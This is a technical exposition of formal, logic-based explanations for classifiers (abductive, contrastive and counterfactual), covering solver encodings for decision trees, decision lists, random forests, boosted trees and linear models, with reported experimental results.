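Listing every explanation took 193 seconds for the hardest prediction, which came from the German credit data. The process finished on Spambase only because the researchers had cut each email down to its ten most influential words. A complete list is therefore realistic for small tables of data, but an applicant with 59 abductive explanations would still need help choosing one.

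### Relevant and necessary features

A feature is relevant to a prediction if at least one abductive explanation contains it, and necessary if every abductive explanation does. At (1,1,1), all three features of the example are relevant and none is necessary. At (1,0,1), the only explanation is {1}, so feature 1 is necessary and the other two are irrelevant.

Checking whether feature i is necessary takes one query, because i is necessary exactly when the set of all the other features is not sufficient. By the duality, this is the same as {i} being a contrastive explanation. If the feature has only a few possible values, one can run the model on each of them, with the other features fixed, instead of using a solver.

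Ignatiev and colleagues found a practical use for such single-feature explanations. They trained boosted trees to distinguish real images of handwritten digits from images made by a generative network, and listed the first 2,000 contrastive explanations of an image, smallest first. For a real 6, many consisted of one pixel at the edge of the image. The generative network sometimes left grey pixels there, and the classifier had learned to use this defect. SHAP also gave high scores to edge pixels but did not show why they mattered. The two methods were also compared on 100 images. The pixels in the 100 smallest contrastive explanations made up about 8% of each image, and 40% of them were also among an equal number of top-ranked SHAP pixels, an overlap well above chance but still less than half.

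Relevance is much harder to decide. Feature i is relevant exactly when some sufficient set W contains it and W∖{i} is not sufficient. Any abductive explanation inside such a W must contain i, since otherwise it would lie inside W∖{i} and make that set sufficient. The difficulty is finding W, and Marques-Silva reports that deciding relevance is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for random forests, boosted trees and neural networks. An auditor can show with one query that every explanation contains a sensitive feature, but may need a long search to show that none does. Duality helps a little, because a feature appears in some abductive explanation exactly when it appears in some contrastive one, so the search can look for either kind.

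### Counterfactuals that guarantee the change

A contrastive explanation guarantees a new class only for its witness, a single input that differs from the instance only on the features in the explanation. For example, a rejected applicant who changes those features to match the witness may still be rejected if any other entry in the form has also changed.

The philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis analysed statements of the form "if A were true, B would be true" as claims about all the closest possible worlds in which A is true. For a classifier, the worlds are inputs, and their distance from the instance is the number of features on which they differ from it. A "closest-world" explanation lists all the closest inputs of another class. For x₁ ∨ (x₂ ∧ x₃) at (0,1,0), which has class 0, these are (1,1,0) and (0,1,1). The list can be exponentially long, or infinite if features take real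 values.

In 2026, Ignatiev and colleagues proposed a more modest alternative, the conjunctive counterfactual explanation. It consists of a set of features to change, a witness that gives their new values, and a "support", which is a set of features to keep as they are. Every input that meets these conditions has the new class, whatever the remaining features are. The construction combines two familiar steps:

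1. Find a contrastive explanation β of the instance, with a witness y of class q.
2. Find an abductive explanation α of the prediction q at y. Only features outside β need testing.
3. Return β, y and the support α∖β.

The features in β need no testing because every sufficient set T for y contains all of them. Let u be the input that has y's values on T and the instance's values elsewhere. Since u agrees with y on T, it has class q. It differs from the instance only on features in both T and β. If T lacked some feature of β, the changed features would form a proper subset of β that is enough to alter the prediction, so β would not be irreducible.

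The guarantee holds because fixing α at y's values forces class q, and y matches the instance on every feature outside β. If both steps use deletion, the construction takes at most 2m − |β| queries.

At (0,1,0), one contrastive explanation is {3}, with the witness (0,1,1). The prediction at the witness has the abductive explanation {2,3}, so the support is {2}. Setting x₃ to 1 and keeping x₂ at 1 therefore gives class 1 for any value of x₁. The other contrastive explanation is {1}, with the witness (1,1,0). The prediction there has the abductive explanation {1}, so the support is empty, and setting x₁ to 1 gives class 1 for any values of the other features.

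### One construction, two models and two solvers

Ignatiev and colleagues tested the construction on 3,755 predictions from 21 tabular datasets with 7 to 60 features. On each dataset, they trained boosted trees and a ReLU network with hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons. They used a MaxSAT solver for queries about the trees and the MILP solver Gurobi, with Fischetti and Jo's encoding, for queries about the networks. Every run finished within the limit of five minutes per explanation on a laptop. The table gives means, with medians in brackets where available.

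| | Boosted trees, MaxSAT | ReLU networks, MILP |
|---|---|---|
| Time, abductive (s) | 1.53 (0.27) | 0.24 (0.08) |
| Time, contrastive (s) | 0.78 (0.18) | 0.06 (0.03) |
| Time, counterfactual (s) | 2.10 (0.50) | 0.31 (0.08) |
| Size of an abductive explanation | 9.0 (8) | 19.7 (15) |
| Features to change | 2.0 (1) | 2.1 (1) |
| Features in the support | 8.2 (7) | 20.6 (17) |
| Features left free | 58.3% | 17.4% |
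| Cases with no free feature | 0.2% | 21.8% |

Computing a counterfactual took about as long as computing a contrastive and an abductive explanation together, as expected from the construction. At least half of the counterfactuals changed only one feature. For the trees, the guarantee left more than half of the features free on average. For the networks, it was much narrower, and in more than a fifth of cases it covered only the witness. Choosing a witness whose class wins by a larger margin reduced that share to 11.8% and added about 4 milliseconds per prediction. The guarantee for networks also has a small gap, because the queries only detect a rival score that leads by at least 10⁻⁴ and can miss an input where the lead is smaller.

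Closest-world explanations were much harder to compute. Ignatiev and colleagues tried them only on the trees, whose thresholds divide each real-valued feature into finitely many intervals. Of the 3,755 searches, 428 reached the five-minute limit. The median time was 2.2 seconds. Counting the timed-out searches as 300 seconds each gives a mean of 51.9 seconds, so the true mean is higher. The completed searches found between 1 and 17,697 closest worlds, with a median of 19.

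The researchers also compared their counterfactuals with those of three tools that return a single changed input. The closest competitor was DiCE, which changed an average of 2.3 features for the trees and 2.1 for the networks. The new method changed no more features than DiCE in 87% of cases for the trees and 80% for the networks. DiCE was faster on the trees and slower on the networks. Counting changed features favours a method that looks for irreducible sets, whereas one of the other tools minimises the size of the changes. A counterfactual that changes only one feature may also require an unrealistic change to it.

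The experiment is good evidence that the procedure can be separated from the model. The same construction explained the same predictions for two very different kinds of model, through unrelated encodings and solvers. The proofs had already established that the results would be correct, and the experiment showed that both oracles were fast enough. But each solver handled only one kind of model, so the shorter times for the networks do not show that MILP is a faster oracle than MaxSAT. The networks had at most 1,121 parameters, and both encodings came from earlier research on their particular kind of model. How much an explanation leaves free also depended heavily on the model.

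### A query language for explanations

Each kind of explanation so far has come with its own algorithm. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in *EXPLAINER*, instead propose a language, ExplAIner, in which users describe the explanation they want with a logical formula, much as they would query a database. The language is for models with Boolean features and two classes. Its variables stand for partial inputs, in which each feature is 0, 1 or undefined.

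It builds on an earlier language, FOIL, which has two basic relations. One holds if a complete input has the positive class. The other, y ⊆ x, holds if x agrees with y on every feature that y defines. These relations can define abductive explanations. But Arenas and colleagues prove that no FOIL formula can define a smallest explanation, even for decision trees, because a fixed formula cannot compare the sizes of arbitrarily large sets. Under standard assumptions, some FOIL queries also cannot be answered with a polynomial number of SAT calls.

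ExplAIner adds a relation that compares how many features two partial inputs define, and conditions stating that every completion of a partial input has the positive class, or that every completion has the negative class. It also limits how formulas can alternate "for all" and "there is". If wAXp(x, y) means that y is a sufficient set for the input x, then y is a smallest explanation when

wAXp(x, y) ∧ ∀z [z ≺ y → ¬wAXp(x, z)],

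where z ≺ y means that z defines fewer features than y. Replacing ≺ with ⊂ gives the irreducible explanations. The language can also express contrastive explanations, relevant and necessary features, and the smallest number of changes that alters the class.

A program can evaluate any fixed ExplAIner query with a fixed number of SAT calls if it can check in polynomial time whether all completions of a partial input have the same class. Evaluating a query only tests a proposed answer, so to compute answers, Arenas and colleagues define a fragment called Opt-FOIL, in which the user states a condition and an order of preference, such as "fewer features" or an order that ignores gender. The algorithm finds any solution, then uses the SAT solver to search for better ones until none exists. They prove that a polynomial number of calls is enough.

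This does not contradict the Σ₂ᵖ-hardness of smallest explanations, because the fast check removes one of the two sources of difficulty. For a decision tree, one can check a set of features by following every branch that agrees with the fixed values and looking at the leaves, so the SAT solver only has to search for the set. The same holds for certain restricted circuits and logical formulas, such as those with at most two literals per clause. It does not hold in general for neural networks or large tree ensembles, where checking a single set of features is already hard.

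## Extending the method to decision trees, rule lists and tree ensembles

The deletion loop also explains models built from if-then tests, given an oracle that suits each kind of model.

| Model | How it chooses a class | Oracle | Cost of one query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | a single path of tests | scan of the paths | linear in the size of the tree |
| Decision list | the first rule that applies | SAT solver | coNP-complete |
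| Random forest | majority vote of many trees | SAT solver with a counting constraint | coNP-complete |
| Boosted trees | sum of many trees' scores | SMT or MaxSAT solver | coNP-complete |

In a coNP-complete problem, a counterexample is easy to check, but no known algorithm can always establish in polynomial time that there is none.

### Decision trees

A decision tree sends each input along a path of tests to a leaf, which gives the class. Any counterexample must follow a path to a leaf of another class, so a set of features is sufficient exactly when each of these paths contains a test that the fixed values fail. The oracle only has to check these paths one by one. If a path tests the same feature twice, the oracle should skip paths that no input can follow, such as one that requires an age below 25 and later an age above 30.

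*SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2021) discusses a tree for the function (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (x₃ ∧ x₄). The tree has seven paths, four of which lead to class 0. The input (1,0,1,1) has class 1, and for each path to class 0, the last column lists the features whose values in this input conflict with the path.

| Path | Tests | Class | Failed on |
|---|---|---|---|
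| A | x₁=0, x₃=0 | 0 | 1, 3 |
| B | x₁=0, x₃=1, x₄=0 | 0 | 1, 4 |
| C | x₁=1, x₂=0, x₃=0 | 0 | 3 |
| D | x₁=1, x₂=0, x₃=1, x₄=0 | 0 | 4 |
| E | x₁=0, x₃=1, x₄=1 | 1 | |
| F | x₁=1, x₂=0, x₃=1, x₄=1 | 1 | |
| G | x₁=1, x₂=1 | 1 | |

The deletion loop first frees feature 1. The value x₃ = 1 still blocks paths A and C, and x₄ = 1 still blocks paths B and D. Freeing feature 2 changes nothing. Freeing feature 3 opens path A, with the counterexample (0,0,0,1), so the loop keeps feature 3. Freeing feature 4 opens path B, with the counterexample (0,0,1,0), so the loop keeps feature 4 too. The explanation is {3,4}.

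The last column also gives the contrastive explanations, which are its irreducible sets, {3} and {4}. Changing the features listed for a path allows the input to follow that path. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that every contrastive explanation of a tree's prediction comes from one of its paths in this way. A prediction therefore has fewer contrastive explanations than the tree has leaves, and a smallest abductive explanation is a smallest hitting set of those contrastive explanations.

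### Why a path is not a good explanation

People commonly treat the path an input follows as the explanation of its class. In the example, the input follows path F, which has four tests, although two features are enough to determine the class. The tree tests x₁ and x₂ first because they settle the class of some other inputs. They don't settle the class of this input, but they are still on its path.

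A path can contain arbitrarily many more tests than an explanation needs. For example, a tree may output 1 when at least one of n Boolean features is 1, and 0 otherwise. However the tree is arranged, it must test all n features before it can output 0 for an input of all zeros. If the last feature tested is 1 instead, the path still has n tests, but that feature alone is an explanation.

Izza and colleagues prove that only a very restricted class of functions has decision trees whose paths contain no unnecessary conditions. They also found paths with unnecessary conditions in almost all the trees they examined, including textbook examples and trees that other researchers had optimised for minimum size. They warn that in medicine these conditions could distract a physician from the symptoms that matter. Removing them takes negligible time.

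The loop can also work with the tests on a path instead of the instance's exact values. If the path of a 42-year-old applicant includes the test "age at least 30", the loop can keep or drop that test instead of the value 42. The result then applies to every input that follows the same path.

### Decision lists

A decision list is an ordered series of rules. The first rule whose conditions all hold determines the class, and a default rule at the end covers the remaining inputs. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva prove that finding even one abductive explanation for a decision list is NP-hard, although lists look as readable as trees.

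The order of the rules causes the difficulty. A leaf of a tree receives the inputs that pass a fixed series of tests. A rule in a list applies only to inputs that meet its conditions and also fail every earlier rule, and each earlier rule can fail in several ways. This is enough to express any SAT problem. For example, the formula (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₃) becomes the following list:

1. If x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, predict "no".
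2. Otherwise, if x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 0, predict "no".
3. Otherwise, predict "yes".

Each of the first two rules applies when one part of the formula is false, so the list predicts "yes" exactly on the formula's solutions. For an input with class "no", the empty set is sufficient exactly when the formula has no solution. An oracle for decision lists must therefore be able to solve SAT.

A SAT solver can answer the query if the encoding has, for each rule j, a variable rⱼ that is true exactly when all the rule's conditions hold. Rule j determines the class when rⱼ is true and r₁, …, rⱼ₋₁ are false. The statement ¬E requires this to hold for some rule with a different class.

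Ignatiev and Marques-Silva give an example with five features, each with the value 0, 1 or 2:

1. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, predict "no".
2. Otherwise, if x₃ ≠ 1, predict "yes".
3. Otherwise, predict "no".

Rule 1 gives the input (1,1,1,1,1) the class "no", so {1,2} is an obvious explanation. The set {3} is also an explanation, because rule 2 cannot apply when x₃ = 1 and no other rule predicts "yes". Someone who looks only at the rule that applied would miss this shorter explanation.

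In their 2021 experiments on lists from practical settings, SAT solvers proved very efficient, and listing every explanation of a prediction was usually feasible.

### Encoding a random forest for a SAT solver

A random forest consists of many decision trees trained on different samples of the data, and it predicts the class with the most votes. Scanning paths no longer works, because a counterexample must follow one path in every tree, and the same feature values must satisfy all of those paths.

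Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, showed how to write the whole forest in propositional logic. Their example has three trees that predict heart disease:

- Tree 1 votes "yes" if the patient has blocked arteries and chest pain.
- Tree 2 votes "yes" if circulation is poor and weight is above 75.
- Tree 3 votes "yes" if circulation is good and arteries are blocked, or if circulation is poor and there is chest pain.

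Otherwise, each tree votes "no". The patient has blocked arteries, poor circulation, chest pain and a weight of 70. Trees 1 and 3 vote "yes", so the forest predicts heart disease. The encoding has four parts.

1. **Feature values.** A Boolean feature becomes one variable, and a categorical feature gets one variable per value. For a numerical feature, the encoding collects every threshold at which any tree splits it and gives each interval between thresholds its own variable. Weight has one threshold, so there are two intervals: up to 75 and above 75.
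2. **Paths.** Each path becomes an implication from its tests to a vote. For tree 1, these are blocked ∧ pain → yes₁, blocked ∧ ¬pain → no₁, and ¬blocked → no₁.
3. **Votes.** Each tree votes for exactly one class.
4. **Counting.** The statement ¬E is that another class wins, which here means that at least two of no₁, no₂ and no₃ are true.

The intervals lose no information, because the forest treats all weights in the same interval identically. An explanation that fixes weight at 70 also holds for every weight up to 75, so the objection that explanations with real-valued features cover almost no other inputs does not apply to trees.

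The deletion loop now runs as before. When it frees the arteries feature, the solver finds a patient without blocked arteries for whom trees 1 and 2 vote "no". When it frees chest pain, the solver finds a patient without chest pain for whom the same two trees vote "no". Freeing both circulation and weight produces no counterexample, because trees 1 and 3 still vote "yes". The explanation is therefore blocked arteries and chest pain.

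With more than two classes, the count must compare a rival class k with the predicted class c. Suppose there are M trees. Class k has more votes than c exactly when

(votes for k) + (trees that do not vote for c) ≥ M + 1.

For example, if k has 41 votes out of 100 and c has 40, the left side is 41 + (100 − 40) = 101. If the forest breaks ties in favour of k, the bound is M. Izza and Marques-Silva use extra variables to select the rival class, so two such constraints are enough for any number of classes. Standard techniques turn the constraints into propositional clauses.

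The encoding assumes that every vote counts equally. Scikit-learn's forests average the trees' probabilities instead, so Izza and Marques-Silva had to modify the library for their experiments. An unmodified scikit-learn forest needs one of the encodings for summed scores described below.

### Why voting makes the problem hard

Izza and Marques-Silva also proved that deciding whether a given set is an abductive explanation of a forest's prediction is Dᴾ-complete. Problems in Dᴾ combine an NP question with a coNP question. Here, the coNP question is whether the set is sufficient, meaning that no counterexample exists. The NP question is whether it is irreducible, meaning that removing any one of its features allows a counterexample.

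The hardness proof turns any disjunction of n conjunctions into a forest. Each conjunction gets a tree that votes 1 when it holds and 0 otherwise, and another n − 1 trees always vote 1. A majority of the 2n − 1 trees requires n votes, so the forest outputs 1 exactly when at least one conjunction holds. For x₁ ∨ (x₂ ∧ x₃), the forest has one tree for x₁, one for x₂ ∧ x₃ and one that always votes 1. Checking whether a set of literals is a prime implicant of such a formula was already known to be Dᴾ-complete, so the same check is Dᴾ-hard for forests, even though each tree is simple.

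Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations*, replace the hard query with a stricter one. They scan the paths of each tree separately to check, in linear time, whether the fixed features force the same vote in a majority of the trees. This condition is monotone, so the usual loop finds an irreducible set that meets it, which they call a "majoritary reason".

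Every majoritary reason is sufficient, but it may contain unnecessary features. In one example, a three-tree forest recognises a kind of orchid from four features. For the input (1,1,1,1), {1,4} is an abductive explanation, but the majoritary reasons are {1,2,4}, {1,3,4} and {2,3,4}. Fixing features 1 and 4 always secures two votes, but not always from the same two trees, as a majoritary reason requires.

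In their experiments, majoritary reasons were nevertheless slightly smaller on average than the abductive explanations found with a solver. The exact loop can also start from a majoritary reason and use the SAT solver to remove any features that are still unnecessary.

### How fast the SAT encoding was in 2021

Izza and Marques-Silva tested their encoding on 32 datasets with 4 to 64 features and 2 to 26 classes. Each forest had 100 trees of depth 3 to 8. The average time per explanation on a dual-core laptop was below one second on all but three datasets. The table shows times in seconds for six of the 32 datasets, including the average for Anchors, the sampling-based tool, on the same predictions.

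| Dataset | Features | Classes | Nodes in forest | Clauses | Average | Longest | Anchors average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| banknote | 4 | 2 | 2,772 | 16,776 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| ann-thyroid | 21 | 3 | 2,192 | 29,230 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| magic | 10 | 2 | 9,840 | 66,776 | 0.14 | 2.13 | 0.91 |
| biodegradation | 41 | 2 | 4,420 | 23,842 | 0.29 | 2.27 | 4.07 |
| pendigits | 16 | 10 | 12,004 | 59,922 | 0.94 | 4.11 | 3.68 |
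| karhunen | 64 | 10 | 6,198 | 70,224 | 2.78 | 14.64 | 28.15 |

The SAT method was faster than Anchors on 8,438 of 8,746 predictions, even though only the SAT method provides a guarantee. Anchors took about 14 times as long on average, but it has to work without access to the model's internals.

Abductive explanations can be long even when they are quick to compute. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) compares abductive explanations of random forests with "direct" ones, which collect every test on the paths of the trees that voted for the winning class. On the Adult census data, direct explanations averaged 108 conditions and abductive explanations 19, which is a useful reduction but still more than most people would find easy to take in. Rules from Anchors averaged only three conditions and applied to 36% of the data, compared with 3% for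 the abductive explanations.

### Compiling a forest into a circuit

The SAT encoding handles one query at a time. Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, convert the forest once into a formula for each class and then derive the explanations from those formulas. Shih and colleagues had earlier taken this approach with Bayesian networks, compiling them into diagrams before explaining them.

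The main obstacle is counting the trees' votes, because SAT encodings do this with auxiliary variables, while a formula for a class should contain only the features. Ji and Darwiche use a sorting network, a fixed arrangement of comparators that sorts any list of inputs. A comparator for two true-or-false values outputs their "or" first and their "and" second, which puts any true value ahead of a false one. After sorting, the k-th output is true exactly when at least k inputs are true. If the inputs are formulas for the votes of three trees, the second output is a formula for the majority vote.

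This first step is fast. On 19 datasets, with 15 to 100 trees of depth 4, it took at most 7.11 seconds for all classes together. With 1,000 trees, the slowest case took 324 seconds and produced circuits with 3.8 million nodes. For a forest of 100 trees on the phoneme dataset, an earlier method needed 1,788 seconds and 1.4 million nodes, while the new circuits needed 0.30 seconds and 6,199 nodes. The machines differed, but hardware cannot explain a gap this large.

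Listing explanations efficiently requires converting the circuits into decision graphs in which no path tests a feature for a value that earlier tests have ruled out. This second step takes more computation than the first. The table shows the average time to build these graphs for one class, followed by the average number of abductive explanations per prediction and the time to list them all.

| Dataset | Trees | Time to compile (s) | Explanations | Time to list (s) |
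|---|---|---|---|---|
| banknote | 100 | 14.4 | 1.1 | 0.0001 |
| phoneme | 64 | 287.9 | 2.9 | 0.0004 |
| ann-thyroid | 100 | 2,227.6 | 3.5 | 0.03 |
| segment | 12 | 115.7 | 28.9 | 0.32 |
| ionosphere | 16 | 454.7 | 761.0 | 77.3 |
| wine-recog | 25 | 3,154.9 | 40.3 | 1.30 |

Compilation saves time only if users want many explanations. The 2021 SAT method took 0.13 seconds per explanation on ann-thyroid, for a forest of nearly the same size, so it could compute about 17,000 single explanations in the time needed to compile one class. But someone who wants every explanation of many predictions can get them with little further computation after compilation. The graphs also give the smallest number of features that must change to alter a prediction, which averaged less than two on every dataset.

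### Boosted trees and summed scores

Boosted trees also combine many trees, but each leaf contains a numeric score instead of a class. With two classes, the model adds a constant to the sum of the trees' scores, and predicts class +1 if the total is at least 0 and class −1 otherwise. Counting votes is not enough, because one tree with a score of 3 can outweigh two trees with scores of −1.

SMT solvers were a natural first choice because they combine logical conditions with arithmetic. Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, use this kind of encoding. Each path implies the value of a variable oₕ, the output of tree h, and the query asks whether the sum of these variables can fall on the other side of 0. One of their example trees uses a person's age and income:

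- age ≥ 30 and income ≥ 50,000 → o₁ = −1
- age ≥ 30 and income < 50,000 → o₁ = 1
- 25 ≤ age < 30 → o₁ = 3
- age < 25 → o₁ = −2

Suppose a second tree gives o₂ = 1 if debt is below 10,000 and o₂ = −2 otherwise, and the constant is 0. A 27-year-old with an income of 40,000 and a debt of 5,000 has a score of 3 + 1 = 4, which gives class +1. Age alone is sufficient for this class because the score cannot fall below 3 − 2 = 1. Debt alone is not sufficient, since someone younger than 25 with the same debt has a score of −2 + 1 = −1.

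*Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (Ignatiev, Izza, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2022) proposes a MaxSAT solver as the oracle. The features and paths are encoded as hard propositional constraints, as they are for random forests. The scores become weights on soft constraints, and the solver searches for the input that most favours another class.

MaxSAT weights cannot be negative, but the scores can be shifted. One way is to weight each leaf by the highest score in its tree minus its own score. The highest scores in the example are 3 and 1.

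| Leaf | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| age ≥ 30, income ≥ 50,000 | −1 | 4 |
| age ≥ 30, income < 50,000 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 ≤ age < 30 | 3 | 0 |
| age < 25 | −2 | 5 |
| debt < 10,000 | 1 | 0 |
| debt ≥ 10,000 | −2 | 3 |

Every input reaches one leaf in each tree, so its total weight is 4 minus its score. The class changes exactly when the weight exceeds 4. With age fixed at 27, the largest possible weight is 0 + 3 = 3, so age is sufficient. With only debt fixed, the solver can reach a weight of 5 + 0 = 5, which gives the counterexample with an age below 25.

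The query thus becomes an optimisation problem with no real-number variables. The solver can stop once it finds a weight above 4 or proves that none exists, so it does not always need the exact maximum. Ignatiev and colleagues also used a MaxSAT oracle for the boosted trees in their 2026 counterfactual experiment.

Another test, similar to the one behind majoritary reasons, requires less computation. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) uses it for "tree-specific" explanations. The test adds up the worst score that each tree could give on its own. If the total still favours the predicted class, the fixed features are sufficient. But the test may keep unnecessary features, because the worst scores may require incompatible inputs. For example, one tree's worst leaf may require an age below 25 and another's an age above 60.

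### Guaranteeing the model's confidence

An ordinary abductive explanation guarantees the class but not the classifier's confidence, so it can cover borderline cases. In the example above, the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts the person's score of 4 to a probability of 98% for class +1. But fixing age guarantees only a score of at least 1, or a probability of at least 73%.

Chagas and colleagues call this lowest score the explanation's "minimum confidence threshold" and compute it with an optimising SMT solver. Users can require it to be at least some value τ, which cannot exceed the instance's own score. (For class −1, the inequalities are reversed.) The deletion loop removes a feature only if the lowest score remains at or above τ. Fixing more features never lowers the lowest score, so the condition is monotone and one pass again gives an irreducible set.

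If τ = 2 in the example, which corresponds to 88%, age alone is no longer enough. The loop returns age and debt, which together guarantee the full score of 4. This set is irreducible only for the stronger guarantee. It is not an abductive explanation in the usual sense, because debt is not needed to guarantee the class.

Chagas and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, explaining 100 predictions from each class. The table shows the averages for class +1, with scores converted to probabilities. In the last two columns, the score must be at least 75% of the instance's original score.

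| Dataset | Features | Model's confidence | Guaranteed, ordinary | Size, ordinary | Guaranteed, with threshold | Size, with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 10 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 3.5 | 0.81 | 5.3 |
| Adult | 14 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 4.9 | 0.84 | 6.7 |
| Mushroom | 22 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 3.3 | 0.99 | 8.0 |
| Spambase | 57 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 13.3 | 0.89 | 19.1 |

The ordinary explanations covered inputs on which the model was close to undecided, even when the model was confident about the instance being explained. The stronger guarantee made explanations 44% longer for Spambase and more than twice as long for Mushroom. Chagas and colleagues call the increase modest, but they measure it against the total number of features in the dataset.

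For 1% to 34% of predictions, depending on the dataset and class, the method found another explanation of the same size with a better guarantee. An explanation with a better guarantee may also use different features. For one person in the Adult data, an ordinary explanation with five features guaranteed only 51%. An explanation with six features guaranteed 89%, and it shared only capital gains, education and family relationship with the first.

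## Extending the method to other kinds of model

Tree ensembles need a solver because one feature can affect many trees at once. In several other kinds of model, each feature contributes separately or moves the prediction in a known direction, so a little arithmetic can replace the solver. For these models, only the oracle used by the deletion loop changes.

### Linear models and naive Bayes

A two-class linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to a constant to get a score. It predicts the positive class if the score is above 0. Logistic regression and linear support vector machines both choose the class this way and differ only in how training sets the weights.

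A naive Bayes classifier has the same form. It assumes that the features are independent of one another within each class, so the probability of an input in a class is a product with one factor per feature. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which each feature contributes

ln [P(value | positive class) / P(value | negative class)].

*Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a classifier that predicts whether a radio listener is young or older from the stations the listener likes. Station 1 appeals to 95% of young listeners and 3% of older ones, so liking it contributes ln(0.95/0.03) = 3.46 towards "young". The table covers a listener who likes stations 1 and 3 but not 2 or 4.

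| Station | Liked | Contribution | Lowest possible contribution | Possible drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 3.46 | −2.97 | 6.43 |
| 2 | no | 2.95 | −2.95 | 5.90 |
| 3 | yes | −2.83 | −2.83 | 0 |
| 4 | no | 1.17 | −1.32 | 2.49 |

The constant is −2.19 because only one listener in ten is young. The score is therefore 2.56, and the prediction is "young".

Because the contributions add up, the worst case is when every free feature makes its lowest contribution. A set of fixed features is sufficient exactly when the largest drops the free features can cause add up to less than the score. Freeing stations 3 and 4 lowers the score of 2.56 by at most 2.49, which leaves it just above 0. Freeing either station 1 or station 2 could lower it by far more than 2.56, so the only abductive explanation is {1,2}.

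To find a smallest explanation, one sorts the features by possible drop and frees them in increasing order while their total drop stays below the score. No r features have a smaller total drop than the first r in this order, so no sufficient set leaves more features free. Sorting m features takes time proportional to m log m. The argument requires every feature to count equally. If some features were less desirable in an explanation than others, the task would become a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard.

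The 20-feature majority classifier from the section on smallest explanations is also linear. With a constant of −10.5, its score at the instance is 9.5, and each feature can lower the score by 1, so nine features can be free. Sorting finds an 11-feature explanation immediately, whereas the general hitting-set algorithm makes more than 184,000 oracle calls.

Marques-Silva and colleagues also list all explanations of a linear model, with at most about m log m steps between one and the next. Their procedure goes through the features from the largest drop to the smallest and tries both fixing and freeing each one. It reports the fixed features as soon as they form a sufficient set. This set is irreducible because the last feature added has the smallest drop, and if the set was not sufficient without that feature, it cannot be sufficient without one that has a larger drop. The procedure abandons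 a branch if fixing all the remaining features would still not be enough, so it never searches long without finding an explanation.

In tests on naive Bayes classifiers for 37 datasets, the method listed up to a million explanations for each of 94,174 predictions, taking 0.23 seconds per prediction on average and 12 seconds at most. A single explanation took tens of microseconds, compared with 1.55 seconds for Anchors, which had no access to the model's probabilities.

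In a linear model with real-valued features, each feature's contribution is lowest at one end of its range. Only changes in one direction can lower the score, so an explanation can state "income at least 40,000" instead of "income exactly 40,000" and keep its guarantee. For linear models, this answers the objection that abductive explanations cover almost no inputs when features are real-valued.

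### Linear models that may decline to answer

Some classifiers reject an input when its score is too close to the decision boundary, and leave the case to a person. Such a model uses two thresholds, t₋ and t₊: it predicts the positive class for scores above t₊ and the negative class for scores below t₋, and it rejects inputs with scores in between. In *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, Fernandes and Rocha (2026) compute smallest explanations for both class predictions and rejections.

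For an accepted input, sorting still works, with the relevant threshold in place of 0. A rejection is harder to explain because the score must stay between two limits. Let uᵢ be the most that feature i can raise the score s, and dᵢ the most that it can lower it. A set is sufficient for the rejection when the free features satisfy

Σuᵢ ≤ t₊ − s and Σdᵢ ≤ s − t₋.

Checking a given set still takes only two sums. But a feature that can barely raise the score may be able to lower it a lot, so an order that suits one limit can be wrong for the other. Fernandes and Rocha instead use an integer programming solver to choose the features, with one 0–1 variable per feature and the two limits as constraints.

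They compared this with a 2023 method for linear support vector machines, which finds an irreducible explanation by calling a linear programming solver once per feature. Both methods explained logistic regression models on ten datasets. The table shows average explanation sizes for five of them, and average times in milliseconds for rejected inputs.

| Dataset | Features | Accepted, smallest | Accepted, 2023 | Rejected, smallest | Rejected, 2023 | Time, smallest | Time, 2023 |
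|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pima Indians | 8 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 1.9 | 333 |
| Heart Disease | 13 | 7.15 | 7.44 | 6.84 | 6.61 | 2.0 | 974 |
| Spambase | 57 | 28.2 | 30.2 | 44.0 | 48.9 | 5.5 | 3,785 |
| Sonar | 60 | 42.3 | 52.4 | 39.3 | 48.8 | 5.0 | 4,572 |
| MNIST (3 or 8) | 784 | 253 | 361 | 533 | 573 | 167 | 64,727 |

Finding the smallest explanation was hundreds of times faster than finding an irreducible one, although it is harder in theory. This is probably because the older method, which finds irreducible explanations, starts a solver for each entailment check when computing two sums would be enough. A deletion loop that used those sums as its oracle would be a fairer comparison.

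In the table, the supposedly smallest explanations of rejections on Heart Disease are larger on average than those of the 2023 method. This would be impossible if both methods explained the same inputs correctly, so there must be an error in an implementation or in the reported averages.

Explanations of rejections can also be uninformative. The Pima Indians model rejects an input only when the score falls in a band of width 0.08, and each of its three rejections took all eight features to explain. Almost any change to the input moves the score out of such a narrow band.

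### Monotone classifiers

A classifier is monotone if its classes are ordered, as grades are, and raising a feature never lowers the class. Reversing the features with negative weights makes a linear classifier monotone. Banks and schools may want monotone classifiers because a model that gives a student a worse grade for a better exam would be hard to defend.

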